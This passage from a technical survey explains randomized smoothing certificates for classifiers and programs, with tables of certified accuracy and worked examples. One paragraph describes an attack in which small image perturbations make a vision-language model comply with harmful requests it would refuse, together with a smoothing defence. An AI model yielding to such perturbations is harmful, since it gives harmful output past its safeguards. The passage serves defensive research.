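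Transforming the score by Φ⁻¹ gives a larger guaranteed distance. The plain bound on the slope is 0.40/σ, or 0.80 for σ = 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 would need a distance of at least (0.9 − 0.5)/0.80 = 0.50 to fall to one half. The transformed score raises this minimum to 0.64, because the probability can't fall at the steepest rate over the whole distance.

Two groups had proved smaller radii before 2019. Lecuyer and colleagues, who introduced PixelDP, trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues then got a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how much two distributions differ. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, restate the formula of Li and colleagues, which makes a comparison possible. These are the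 radii for two labels and σ = 0.5:

| Vote share of A | Plain Lipschitz bound | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The plain bound cannot exceed 0.63 here, even if every vote goes to A, while the other two grow without limit as A's share of the votes approaches 1. In every row, the radius from Li and colleagues is about a fifth smaller than the best possible one. Cohen and colleagues found that the radius from Lecuyer and colleagues is much smaller still.

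### What a finite number of votes can certify

In practice the certified radius is limited, because we cannot establish from a finite number of votes that a probability is 1. Suppose all n votes go to A. If A's true probability were q, this would happen with probability qⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.001, we can rule out only values of q for which qⁿ is below 0.001, so the lower bound on A's probability is p = 0.001^(1/n).

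| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times as many votes add only about half a σ to the certified radius. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 votes, which Cohen and colleagues round to 100,000, and 6σ would take about 7 billion. This limit on the radius applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label. To certify larger distances, we have to use wider noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

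Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid most of these runs. They run the network once and replace all but its last layer with a linear approximation around the input. They use this to calculate how the noise spreads the network's scores, then draw votes from the resulting distribution. The method resembles the symbolic interpreter for programs and has a similar weakness. Its confidence bound covers the random error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but their certified accuracies aren't directly comparable with those from real votes.

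### Changing the noisy copies and discarding them

The theorem allows any original classifier, including a program that removes noise from an image and then passes the result to a neural network. We can therefore process each noisy copy before classifying it. The votes are valid as long as every copy goes through the same steps and every copy's vote is counted.

Discarding the copies on which the classifier is unsure and calculating A's share from the rest, however, can give a wrong radius, as Khilji and colleagues show. In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The filter keeps only copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 has 58 per cent of the remaining votes, which the usual formula turns into a radius of 0.19. But the filter and labels are symmetric around 0, so the label changes there, only 0.1 away.

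The formula fails because the proof compares the probability of one fixed region under two clouds, but the share among the remaining votes also depends on how many copies the filter keeps, and that number changes as the input moves. In a case study of AuditVotes, a released confidence filter, Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside radii computed this way. They also prove that this share alone can't guarantee any positive radius unless something more is known about the filter. For example, the usual formula is valid if the filter keeps a convex set of points, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

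Dividing by the number of all copies, including the discarded ones, fixes this for an arbitrary filter. In the example, label 0 then has a share of 0.184 and label 1 has 0.136. The full formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1, the true distance. The simplified formula would not help, since neither label has more than half of all the copies.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy at a radius r, the percentage of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at radius 1, 19 per cent at radius 2 and 12 per cent at radius 3. Random guessing would label 0.1 per cent of images correctly. They tested 500 images, so the 49 per cent figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At the time, no other kind of certified defence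 had worked on ImageNet at full resolution.

(Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the result at radius 2. That can't be right, because 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5 can certify at most 1.91. They probably used σ = 1, as at radius 3.)

An ordinary network isn't suitable as the original classifier because it wasn't trained on images with so much noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed removing the noise first and then using a classifier trained on clean images. Carlini and colleagues improved on this by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models suit the task well because they generate images by removing noise step by step. Both the denoiser and the classifier can be existing models.

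Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this combination in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. With σ = 0.5, it reached a certified accuracy of 64.4 per cent at radius 0.5 and 52.4 per cent at radius 1. These are both about 15 points higher than the 2019 figures, even though they used only 10,000 votes per image instead of 100,000. The theorem and voting procedure were the same, so the gain came from classifiers that make fewer mistakes under noise.

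Dual RS, the method Sun and colleagues propose, chooses a noise scale for each image. After fine-tuning, it certified 60.6 per cent of the images at radius 0.5 and 48.0 per cent at radius 1, less than the fixed σ = 0.5 did at either radius. The improvements of 8.6 and 17.1 per cent they report at these radii are over Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. Dual RS outperforms the fixed scale only at larger radii. At radius 2, σ = 0.5 certifies nothing, because 10,000 votes at that scale can't certify a radius above 1.60, while Dual RS certifies 17.0 per cent of the images.

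### Networks built to be Lipschitz

Smoothing gives a classifier a Lipschitz constant by averaging its outputs over noisy inputs. The alternative is to build a network whose scores already have a known Lipschitz constant. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. When the input moves by r, the list of scores moves by at most r, and the gap between two scores shrinks by at most √2 times r. Dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2 therefore gives a certified radius. This takes one run of the network and no voting over samples, so the certificate has no failure probability and the number of samples doesn't cap the radius.

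Such a network is hard to build without making it too weak. Multiplying the constants of ordinary layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but the bound is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, its network shifts some of the features by one position, which also preserves length. The table compares the network's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, with that of smoothing. A dash means the paper's comparison gives no figure for that radius.

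| Method | No perturbation | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019, best σ for each radius | 67 | – | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | – | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0 | – | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual RS, fine-tuned | 74.0 | – | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
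| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 | – |

At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies fewer than half as many images as smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, and fewer than the 2019 result. It also does worse at radius 0.14, where it reaches 41.2 per cent. Smoothing with a denoiser must reach at least 64.4 per cent there, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. These rows differ in model size, training data and type of guarantee, but the 0.1 per cent failure rate of smoothing is too small to explain the gap.

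One likely reason is that smoothing works with any classifier, so it benefits from every improvement in image recognition. A Lipschitz network can adopt a new design only if someone finds a version with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind recent language models and many image classifiers, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form. They know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design. LipNeXt does narrow the gap with smoothing, since the best earlier Lipschitz network in its comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2 per cent at radius 1. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent as Hu and colleagues made the network four times as wide.

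The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The largest LipNeXt, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, certifies 55.8 per cent at radius 0.42. The diffusion denoiser tested by Sun and colleagues, with σ = 0.25, certifies 57.0 per cent at the slightly larger radius of 0.5. LipNeXt is more accurate on unperturbed images, by 92.7 to 86.6 per cent. It certifies 81.7 per cent at radius 0.14, where Sun and colleagues give no figure for smoothing. Lipschitz networks may therefore have the advantage at very small radii on easy images. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found in 2019 that smoothing did better than the strongest rival method of the time at all but the smallest radii, when both used the same small network.

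A certificate without a failure rate is still only as reliable as the code that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although an attack could change the label within that distance for an even larger share of the images. Such errors often come from a standard routine that estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If the routine stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. Rounding can also cause errors. LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its bound depends on how closely the stored matrices remain orthogonal.

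## Choosing the noise for a classifier and paying for it

A program search can end with σ close to zero, but a smoothed classifier adds noise every time it makes a prediction, so its σ has to be a compromise. A larger σ raises the limit on the certified radius, which is 3.20σ for 10,000 votes, but hides more of the image. Sun and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion denoiser, an unmodified classifier and 10,000 votes per image. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

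| Noise scale | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Certifying a radius r requires the winning label to have a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, that is 97.7 per cent at σ = 0.25 but only 69.1 per cent at σ = 1. Even so, σ = 0.25 certifies more images at this radius, because the wider noise reduces the winning label's vote share by more than it lowers the requirement. At r = 0.75, σ = 0.25 requires 99.87 per cent of the votes, and σ = 0.5 certifies the most images. σ = 1 is best only at radii that σ = 0.5 can't certify at all.

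Changing σ can also mean retraining the network. Lin and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 and found that the vote gave the right label for 63.4 per cent of the images if the network had trained on noisy images, and for 8.4 per cent if it hadn't, which is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

### Regions that shrink

Smoothing can lose accuracy even when the original classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose the correct label is A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else, and the original classifier always returns it. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns A only between −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, it returns A only between −0.48 and 0.48, and above σ = 1.48 it never returns A. A class with a single flat boundary loses nothing, so the loss of accuracy depends on the shape of each class's region.

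Smoothing damages enclosed regions more when the input has many numbers. Noise of scale σ on each of d numbers moves the input by a distance close to σ√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with σ = 0.5 almost every noisy copy lies about 194 away from the image. Smoothing would therefore erase a class that filled a ball of radius 190, even though the ball would be almost as wide as the distance between a completely black image and a completely white one, which is 388.

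Mohapatra and colleagues proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that such regions shrink as the noise grows, and showed that some classes therefore lose more accuracy than others. Training the original network on noisy images doesn't necessarily correct this.

### A different σ for each input

The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies from image to image, but choosing σ separately for each image can make the certified radii wrong. Take the classifier from the previous section that returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and 1 everywhere else. With σ = 0.25, 98.6 per cent of the noisy copies of x = 0 get the label −1, which gives a certified radius of 0.55. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns 1 everywhere. If we use σ = 0.25 at x = 0 and σ = 1 at x = 0.1, the label changes from −1 to 1 at a distance of only 0.1. The radius of 0.55 is correct for the classifier smoothed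 with σ = 0.25, but the label at 0.1 comes from a different smoothed classifier.

Sun and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to deal with this. Súkeník and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee for a varying σ, but it allows very little variation. Two other groups divided the input space into regions, each with a constant σ. They created and stored these regions as test inputs arrived, so the certificate for one image could depend on which images came before it.

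Dual RS requires σ to be constant only near the input. If every input within a distance R_σ of x gets the same σ, and the usual certificate at that σ gives a radius R, then the label can't change within the smaller of R_σ and R. Sun and colleagues credit this result to a proof based on Lipschitz constants, which they say avoids a restriction of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But any valid certificate for a fixed σ would work, because every input within that smaller radius gets the same σ.

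To find R_σ, Dual RS treats the choice of σ as another classification task. A small network chooses 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for each image, and ordinary randomized smoothing with a fixed σ of 1 certifies that choice. The system then smooths the image classifier with the chosen σ. Each certificate gets half of the permitted failure rate of 0.001, which barely reduces the radius. In one of the paper's examples, with 100,000 votes, the radius drops from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

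After fine-tuning, Dual RS certifies 45.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 6.7 per cent at radius 2. No single σ in the table above does as well at both. But σ = 0.5 does better at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, and Dual RS certifies more images than the best fixed σ only from radius 1.75. Fine-tuning may explain that advantage, since the fixed-σ results used an unmodified classifier. With the same unmodified classifier, Dual RS certified fewer images than the best fixed σ at every radius for which the paper gives both figures. Dual RS is therefore most useful when we don't know in advance which radius will matter.

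Offering more choices of σ didn't help either. When Sun and colleagues added 0.75 to the list, certified accuracy fell at every radius, probably because more choices create more borders between regions with different σ, and an image near a border has a small R_σ.

Dual RS took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Finding the best σ for every image in the ImageNet training set took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

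### What the radius means for each pixel

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single number in the input, known as the ℓ∞ distance, instead of the Euclidean distance. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which questions the security value of certificates, gives a general rule for converting between such distances. For an input of d numbers, a Euclidean radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d.

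For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.0013 in every number, or about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every number by one step moves the image by 1.52. Covering changes of 8 steps in every number would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 votes, that radius requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

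Changing the kind of noise doesn't solve this problem if the certificate has to hold for every classifier. Consider a classifier that compares the average of all d numbers with a threshold. If we add independent noise with standard deviation s to each number, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only s/√d. An attacker who adds ε to every number moves the average by ε, so the smoothed label can change once ε is a small multiple of s/√d. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the average of many independent draws is close to Gaussian.

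Three papers from 2020 proved broader versions of this limit:

- Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, covered a large family of noise distributions that treat each number independently. The largest ℓ∞ radius they can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.
- Blum and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, didn't assume independence. They showed that noise which protects every classifier against changes of size ε must have a standard deviation proportional to ε√d on nearly every pixel.
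- Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a similar limit for any certificate that uses only how often each label occurs under the noise.

These results don't rule out larger radii for a classifier we know more about. For example, we could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and classify the resulting 56 × 56 image. The averaging can't increase the ℓ∞ size of an attack, and it reduces d to 9,408. A radius of 0.5 on the small image then guarantees 1.3 brightness steps instead of 0.33, but the classifier loses the fine detail. Sun and colleagues also mention a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues that splits a fixed noise budget between two stages. It works for the ℓ∞ distance but doesn't extend to Euclidean distance.

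### The price of the votes

Lin and colleagues took about 124 seconds per ImageNet image to collect 100,000 votes on a fast graphics processor. A small CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to cast fewer votes, which keeps the guarantee but shortens the certified radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive an approximate rule for the loss. If most inputs have a vote share above 0.7, the average certified radius with n votes is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of what unlimited votes would give, where z is 3.29 for a failure rate of 0.001. This comes to 46 per cent for 100 votes, 83 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 10,000, so cutting the votes from 10,000 to 100 roughly halves the average radius.

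Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues that linearizes most of the network, cuts the time to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet and 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. They state that it preserves formal guarantees, but their results make this hard to accept. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, smoothed with σ = 0.5, they report these certified accuracies in per cent:

| Method | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
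|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees the label that wins the real vote, which is usually wrong for these networks. The linear approximation mostly returns the right label, so it must define a different classifier. The theorem doesn't cover this classifier, because the theorem requires the same original function at every input and the linear approximation changes from one input to the next. The method therefore has no proof that its labels are stable, although they may still be stable in practice.

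In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average. Their method, ProxC, approves an input if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full voting certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs and pick the lowest value at which ProxC rarely approves inputs that failed the certificate.

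The threshold also has to allow for attacks. The probability that ProxC approves an input is an average over Gaussian noise, so the limit on how fast a smoothed function can change applies to it too. To keep the rate of false approvals below 5 per cent under attacks of radius r, the rate on the calibration inputs must be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this bound is 2.7 per cent at radius 0.14, 0.4 per cent at radius 0.5 and 0.08 per cent at radius 0.75. The method counts one extra failure for the unseen input, so 500 calibration inputs can't establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2 per cent. This is probably why the paper gives no result for the basic method at radius 0.75.

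On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full voting with 2,000 runs of the network certified 70.1 per cent of the images, whether or not their labels were correct. ProxC approved 56.1 per cent with 51 runs, 50 of them used to choose the label. At radius 0.5, full voting certified 54.7 per cent and ProxC approved 29.0 per cent. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried running the full certificate whenever ProxC rejected an image. At radius 0.14, this took 829 runs on average and approved 72.4 per cent of the images. This is more than full voting certified because ProxC approved some images that the full certificate would have rejected.

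The guarantee limits false approvals, in which an attack has changed the input's label, to at most 5 per cent of all future inputs on average. Since ProxC approves only 56 per cent of inputs at radius 0.14, up to 9 per cent of its approvals could be false. The measured rate was only 2.3 per cent of all inputs, but the false approvals may cluster in a few classes. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't choose which images arrive. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets.

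### Inputs that can't take Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise can be added to pixel brightness but not to discrete data such as words. Smoothing can use other kinds of noise, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form that also covers discrete data. It needs a noise distribution for each input and a limit on how much the probability of any set can differ between two of these distributions.

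Suppose the input is a list of yes-or-no answers, and the noise flips each answer with probability 0.4. If an attacker changes one answer, each possible noisy list becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. If label A had 90 per cent of the votes before the change, the other labels' share rises from 10 per cent to at most 15 per cent, so A keeps at least 85 per cent.

For text, a natural measure of distance is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) inserted, deleted or replaced. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested an existing certificate based on this distance on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. It certified the correct topic for 84.7 per cent of the articles against one inserted token, 60.3 per cent against three and 14.5 per cent against five. The certificate may be useful against small edits, but an attacker who writes the whole prompt isn't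 limited to five tokens. Seferis and colleagues describe choosing a suitable noise distribution for prompts as an open problem.

They therefore add noise only to the image in a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. In the attack they study, small changes to the image make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Their defence keeps the text fixed, runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and uses a second language model to judge each answer as harmful or harmless. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the ordinary certificate applies. For other tasks, the judge can group answers with the same meaning or match them to a robot's list of commands.

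If the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate e, and labels a share q of all answers harmless, the true harmless share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). This is at least q whenever q is above one half and e is below it, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that we can ignore the errors and still get a valid radius. But this can fail if the judge accepts harmful answers more often than it rejects harmless ones. Suppose 45 per cent of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 56 per cent of the answers harmless, although most are harmful. The certificate still holds for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are harmful.

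With LLaVA 1.6 and σ = 0.5, certification on four graphics processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 noisy pictures and about 38 seconds with 1,000. The radius with 100 pictures was about 60 per cent of the radius with 1,000. Certification failed for one of the prompts shown in the paper because the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security and may harm it. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but no evidence that the label is correct or that the input is unaltered. If an attacker moves an image far enough past a boundary, the wrong label gets a certificate too. For example, the one-branch classifier from the previous section returns A if x > 2 and B otherwise, so its certified radius at x = 3 is 1. If an attacker moves an input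 from 1.5 to 3, the label changes from B to A, and the wrong label is certified with that radius.

They also point out that an attacker who can see the radii knows where not to search, so only trusted users should have access to them. The usual certificates don't cover some changes, such as rotating an image. More broadly, they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the way researchers present certificates makes this overconfidence likely.

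Zargarbashi and colleagues give a stronger reply in how they define the use of a certificate. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε. The unaltered input lies within that radius, so it has the same label, and we don't need to know whether an attack took place. In the example above, the attacker moved the input by 1.5. A defender who had planned for attacks of that size would have rejected the altered input, because its certified radius was only 1. Cullen and colleagues agree that the label is safe if the attacker's limit is known, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

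The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a defender can choose a realistic ε and certify enough inputs at that distance. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 68 per cent of the images at radius 0.5 with full voting and a diffusion denoiser. A defender who required that radius would reject almost a third of ordinary images, and would still be protected against a change spread over the whole picture only up to a third of a brightness step per pixel.

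## Certifying a branching program by smoothing it

The radius theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it also covers ordinary code. Suppose a bank's program runs an applicant's figures through a few hundred "if" statements and returns "approve" or "refuse". We can certify its answers by voting over noisy copies of the figures, just as for a neural network. (The figures need comparable scales first, because noise of a sensible size for an age in years would be negligible for an income in euros.)

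Smoothing code differs from smoothing a classifier in two ways. We can read a program's branch conditions, so for some programs we can calculate the vote shares instead of sampling them. Programs also return numbers, lists and sequences of actions, and a majority vote is of little use when almost every noisy run gives a slightly different answer.

### Exact vote shares for one-branch tests

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, calculate the shares for a simple family of programs. A decision stump tests whether one input is above a threshold and returns one of two values between 0 and 1. An ensemble averages the values from many stumps and returns the label 1 if the average is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

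Their method, DRS, first adds up all the stumps that test the same input, which gives one step function per input. The noise on each input is independent, so the outputs of these step functions are too. The probability of landing on a particular step is the difference between two values of Φ. DRS then goes through the inputs one at a time, keeping a table of the probability of every possible running total.

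For example, a program might return "yes" if at least two of the three tests x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₃ > 0 succeed. At the input (1, 1, −0.5) with σ = 1, the tests succeed with probabilities 0.841, 0.841 and 0.309.

| Tests counted so far | No successes | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.159 | 0.841 | – | – |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.025 | 0.267 | 0.708 | – |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.017 | 0.192 | 0.572 | 0.218 |

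Each new entry depends only on the row above. For instance, two successes out of three can come from two successes followed by a failure, or from one success in the first two followed by another success, so the probability is 0.708 × 0.691 + 0.267 × 0.309 = 0.572. The vote share for "yes" is 0.572 + 0.218 = 0.790, and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.790), or 0.81.

Thirty such tests have about a billion combinations of outcomes but only 31 totals. Routes with the same total have the same effect on the final answer, so merging them loses nothing, unlike the merges in the symbolic interpreter. If the stumps return arbitrary fractions, the totals rarely coincide, so Horváth and colleagues round the values to a grid, typically with 100 steps. The calculation is then exact for the rounded ensemble.

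DRS is also fast. It certified a model with more than 500 stumps on about 2,000 images of handwritten digits in 1.2 seconds. The certificate has no failure rate, and the number of sampled votes no longer limits the radius. On one digit task, the average certified radius was 33.1 per cent larger than with 100,000 sampled votes.

Horváth and colleagues compare DRS with an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which trains and certifies stump ensembles without smoothing. The table gives percentages of test cases for the four tasks that have results for both methods, with changes measured by Euclidean distance.

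| Task | Radius | Accuracy, Wang | Accuracy, DRS | Certified, Wang | Certified, DRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 60.6 | 82.5 |
| Pictures of shoes | 0.4 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 51.5 | 84.5 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 95.6 | 99.2 | 63.4 | 96.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.8 | 86.3 | 96.3 | 23.0 | 89.6 |

Part of this gain comes from training. Stumps trained on clean breast cancer data labelled only 26.3 per cent of cases correctly after smoothing with σ = 1. Horváth and colleagues split each training case between the two sides of a threshold, according to the probability that noise puts it on each side. With this rule, accuracy was 100 per cent.

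### The smoothed program and the one the bank runs

The radius of 0.81 in the three-test example applies to the smoothed program. The original program switches from "yes" to "no" when x₁ or x₂ drops to 0, so its own distance to a change of label is exactly 1. We can see this by reading the code, so smoothing isn't needed to find out how stable the program is at this input. (The smoothed program's label first changes at a distance of about 0.97, so its certificate is a little cautious.)

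The original and smoothed programs can also disagree. At (0.1, 0.1, −3), the original returns "yes" because two tests succeed. Under noise with σ = 1, each of these tests fails almost half the time and the third almost never succeeds, so "yes" gets only 29 per cent of the votes. The smoothed program returns "no", with a certified radius of 0.55. If the bank keeps using the original program, this certificate doesn't apply to its decision.

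For larger stump ensembles, a similar table would directly give the original classifier's distance to a label change. For each total, it would store the smallest sum of squared input changes that produces that total, instead of a probability. The smallest entry among the totals that reverse the label is the square of the distance. So we don't need smoothing to analyze rounded stumps, but it can produce a classifier whose label is harder to change.

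Direct analysis is much harder for full decision trees, which each test several inputs in turn. Horváth and colleagues describe exact certification of tree ensembles as intractable in most settings, because the problem is co-NP-complete (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time). DRS can't handle arbitrary tree ensembles either, because the outputs of trees that share inputs aren't independent. Sampled votes still work for these programs.

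DRS adds no noise to inputs that have no numerical scale, such as an applicant's type of job. Instead, it calculates how far a change in each one could move the ensemble's average, adds up the largest of these effects, one for each change allowed, and shifts the whole distribution by the total. On a credit dataset with seven such inputs, it certified 57.1 per cent of cases at radius 1 in the numerical inputs, with both labels given equal weight. This fell to 37.1 per cent if an attacker could also change one of the seven, and to 16.8 per cent if the attacker could change two.

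### Numbers: the median instead of the mean

Suppose a gearbox program chooses gear 2 on half of its noisy inputs and gear 4 on the other half. The mean is gear 3, which the program never chooses on these inputs. The symbolic interpreter had a similar problem in the gearbox search. The mean also has no general Lipschitz constant if the outputs are unbounded.

Even with bounded outputs, the guarantee for the mean can be weak. Suppose a program's outputs could lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, but at our input nearly all noisy runs return a value within 3 of 500. If the input moves by σ/2, the limit on smoothed functions only guarantees that the mean stays between 309 and 691, because the limit depends on the mean and the possible range but not on how closely the outputs cluster.

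Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore use the median output over the noisy runs. To get a guarantee, they pick a value y and ask whether each run's output is at most y. The share of runs where the answer is yes can be treated like a label's vote share, so if it starts at p, it is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after the input moves by r.

Let y be the 69th percentile of the outputs at the original input. The share of outputs at or below y is then 0.69, which is Φ(0.5). After the input moves by σ/2, that share is still at least Φ(0), or one half, so the new median can't be above y. The same argument in the other direction shows that the new median can't be below the original 31st percentile.

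| Change in the input | The new median lies between these original percentiles |
|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 40th and 60th |
| 0.5σ | 31st and 69th |
| σ | 16th and 84th |
| 2σ | 2.3rd and 97.7th |

If the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 1, the median stays between 499.5 and 500.5 after a move of σ/2. The calculation doesn't use the possible range of 0 to 1,000, so the method also works for unbounded outputs.

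We can also define the median so that it is always an output the program can produce. If 75 per cent of the noisy runs choose gear 2 and the rest choose gear 4, the 31st and 69th percentiles are both 2, so the smoothed program stays in gear 2 for any change in the input up to σ/2. With a split of 60 to 40, the 69th percentile is 4, and the guarantee allows either gear.

Unlike the mean, the median doesn't remove jumps. For the one-branch program, more than half of the noisy runs return 1 exactly when x is above the threshold. The median therefore reproduces the original program and doesn't help a search that needs a slope.

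Rare runs also have little effect on the median. If one run in a million returns 1,000,000 and the others return 0, the median is 0. This is helpful if the large value is a glitch, but dangerous if it measures the damage from a crash. We can use a higher percentile instead, because the same argument works for every percentile. For example, if the input moves by σ/2, the new 99th percentile can't exceed the original 99.8th.

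Chiang and colleagues developed the method for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. They treat a box's four coordinates and its label as five numbers and take the median of each. But a detector returns a list whose length and order can change with the noise. If an extra box appears at the top, the third box in one run may correspond to the fourth in another. They therefore group the boxes by label and by region of the picture, then sort each group by location.

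Chiang and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 pictures, with σ = 0.25, 2,000 noisy copies per picture and changes of up to 0.36. They measured average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. YOLOv3 scored 48.7 per cent without smoothing. The best smoothed version scored 32.0 per cent on unaltered pictures, and its guaranteed score under attack was 4.2 per cent. Without the grouping, the guaranteed score was only 1.2 per cent. An actual attack lowered the share of objects found by 1.1 per cent, so they think the guarantee is probably far too pessimistic.

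### Sets, images and other structured outputs

A set of suspicious transactions has no natural order, so taking a median for each position doesn't work. We can still measure how much two sets differ, for example by the share of their combined transactions that appear in only one of them. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires little more than such a distance.

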